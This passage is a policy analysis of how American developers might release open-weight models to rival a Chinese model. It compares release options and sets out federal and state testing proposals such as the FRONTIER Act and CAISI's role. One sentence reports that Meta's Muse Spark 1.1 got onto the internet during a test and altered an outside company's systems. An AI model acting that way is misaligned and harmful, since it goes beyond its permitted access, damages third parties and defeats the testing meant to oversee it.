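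Some people favor exceeding releases. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) argues that keeping the most capable models behind paywalls because of speculative risks could create a "new form of digital feudalism". It notes that OpenAI approved gpt-oss partly because the model was behind the closed frontier. The worry about concentrated power is fair, and a matching release only partly addresses it, since a few companies would still control the best models. But the hacking risks are less speculative now than when the essay appeared in August 2025.

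### How the policies compare

In the table below, E marks entries based mainly on measurements or documented events, and J marks judgements. Entries with no letter follow from the policy's definition.

| Policy | Likely adoption | Transfer to China | Added misuse risk | Effect on the pace of development |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No release | none | none | none | none |
| Closed models after 12 months | moderate (J) | little, while the open lag stays near six months (J) | low, while Chinese releases continue (J) | small (J) |
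| Matching release | uncertain at K3's size (J) | design ideas (J) | near zero, if the match holds in every dangerous field (J) | small, through rivals' reactions (J) |
| Small or specialised models | high (E) | little (J) | low, but rising as small models improve (J) | very small (J) |
| Fully open research models | high among researchers, low in business (J) | methods and data (J) | low (J) | slightly faster (J) |
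| Access for vetted users | approved users only | some, because account checks have failed before (E) | low (J) | small, unless buyers publish what they train (J) |
| Exceeding release | high among demanding programmers while the lead lasts (J) | a head start of up to about six months (J) | high in hacking (E), unknown in biology (J) | largest (J) |

Only three entries rest mainly on evidence, and none of them is in the last column. Small models look good on all four tests, and American companies already make them. But they don't help buyers who need K3's abilities and can't use K3. Whether a large matching release is worthwhile depends largely on how many such buyers there are.

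### Who would do the testing

Most of these policies need someone to test models before release, and in December 2026 no federal law required it. President Trump signed an executive order in June that set up a voluntary programme. Companies could give the government access to powerful new models for up to 30 days before release, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the administration finished the programme's framework in August but had not published it by 10 September.

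The Straits Times discusses the programme's exemption for open-weight models mainly in relation to Chinese models, but Tech Policy Press objects that it makes little sense for American models either. During a test, Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 got onto the internet and altered an outside company's systems. Meta planned to publish the weights of the next version, 1.2.

Washington Examiner's *Trump’s AI exemption isn’t an oversight gap. It’s a national security masterstroke* defends the exemption, arguing that people modify open models so quickly that a federal test could be out of date within days while still giving a model a "misleading government-approved glow". It adds that compulsory testing would favour large companies and help China by slowing American releases. The first objection is partly right. Evaluators can fine-tune a model as an attacker would, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss,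 but they can't foresee every tool that people will attach to it later. That is a reason to leave a margin for error, but a developer who skipped the test would know even less.

The federal tester, CAISI (recently renamed CAISSI), is also weak. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to *Crece la preocupación por la seguridad de la IA en EE. UU*, an Associated Press story carried by El Comercio. It has no permanent director and has stopped publishing its reports, which would make a public matching rule hard to run.

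CAISI's funding matters even if Congress makes testing compulsory. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a proposal for a mandatory CAISI evaluation that could not block a release and would let the developer go ahead if CAISI missed a deadline. Under such a rule, developers would have to wait for the results only if CAISI could finish on time. The institute also suggests that with roughly five leading laboratories to cover, government assessors might be faster and more independent than a new private assessment industry.

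Congress has leaned towards private auditors. The Great American AI Act, a draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released on 4 June, would have authorised $100 million a year for CAISI, ten times its present budget, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. Developers of the most powerful models, if their annual revenue exceeded $500 million, would have had to hire licensed auditors every six months and disclose before each release which risks they had assessed and what they found. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) puts the maximum penalty at $1 million per violation per day.

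The sponsors then split the draft into 11 bills and moved its safety rules into a separate one, the FRONTIER Act, which they introduced on 23 July, according to Saxena. A developer's duties under the act depend on its size, as Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) explains. The government would license competing private verifiers and could revoke their licences for poor work, according to Fathom (2026), a non-profit that promotes this approach. thezvi notes that a new Commerce Department official, rather than CAISI, would enforce the rules, and that the bill would not require developers to bring catastrophic risk below any particular level.

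The bill's threshold may matter more for open weights than any of this, because the bill covers only developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The largest Chinese training runs have used about a fifth of that, so an American startup could probably build a rival to K3 and publish it without going through any of the bill's checks. The bill's emergency shutdown power could not stop people from using copies they had already downloaded.

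Amodei's proposal would close that gap. In his July statement on Anthropic's website, he called for mandatory tests of cyber, biological and alignment risks in all sufficiently capable models, open or closed and from any country. Less capable models, such as those from startups and universities, would be exempt. He accepts that the system would have to be global to work and thinks Beijing might cooperate, at least on biological weapons, because they would harm China too. If Beijing didn't take part, the tests could block an American model while an equally capable Chinese one remained free to download.

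Anthropic and OpenAI both favour federal rules but disagree about how demanding the tests should be. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reports that Anthropic endorsed a Massachusetts bill with independent tests every six months and civil penalties, and that OpenAI endorsed a later version without them.

The FRONTIER Act was still a bill in December. On 19 November, Trahan outlined a rewrite that would keep stronger state laws in force, create an Office of AI Security in the Commerce Department and let officials order developers to fix inadequate safeguards (Broadband Breakfast, *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?*, 2026). She had not released the full text by the end of November. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that she may go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. She may have the votes, since her party takes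 over both chambers in January 2027, but Trump could veto the bill.

*Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2 December 2026) describes states as moving ahead without a comprehensive federal law. California requires large developers of models above 10²⁶ operations to publish their safety plans and report incidents, and Illinois will require annual audits from 2028. The president's Super Intelligence Force started work in mid-October with a 120-day deadline, which falls around mid-February, and told developers to report incidents (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). For now, an American company that wants to publish an equivalent of K3 decides for itself whether its model is equivalent.
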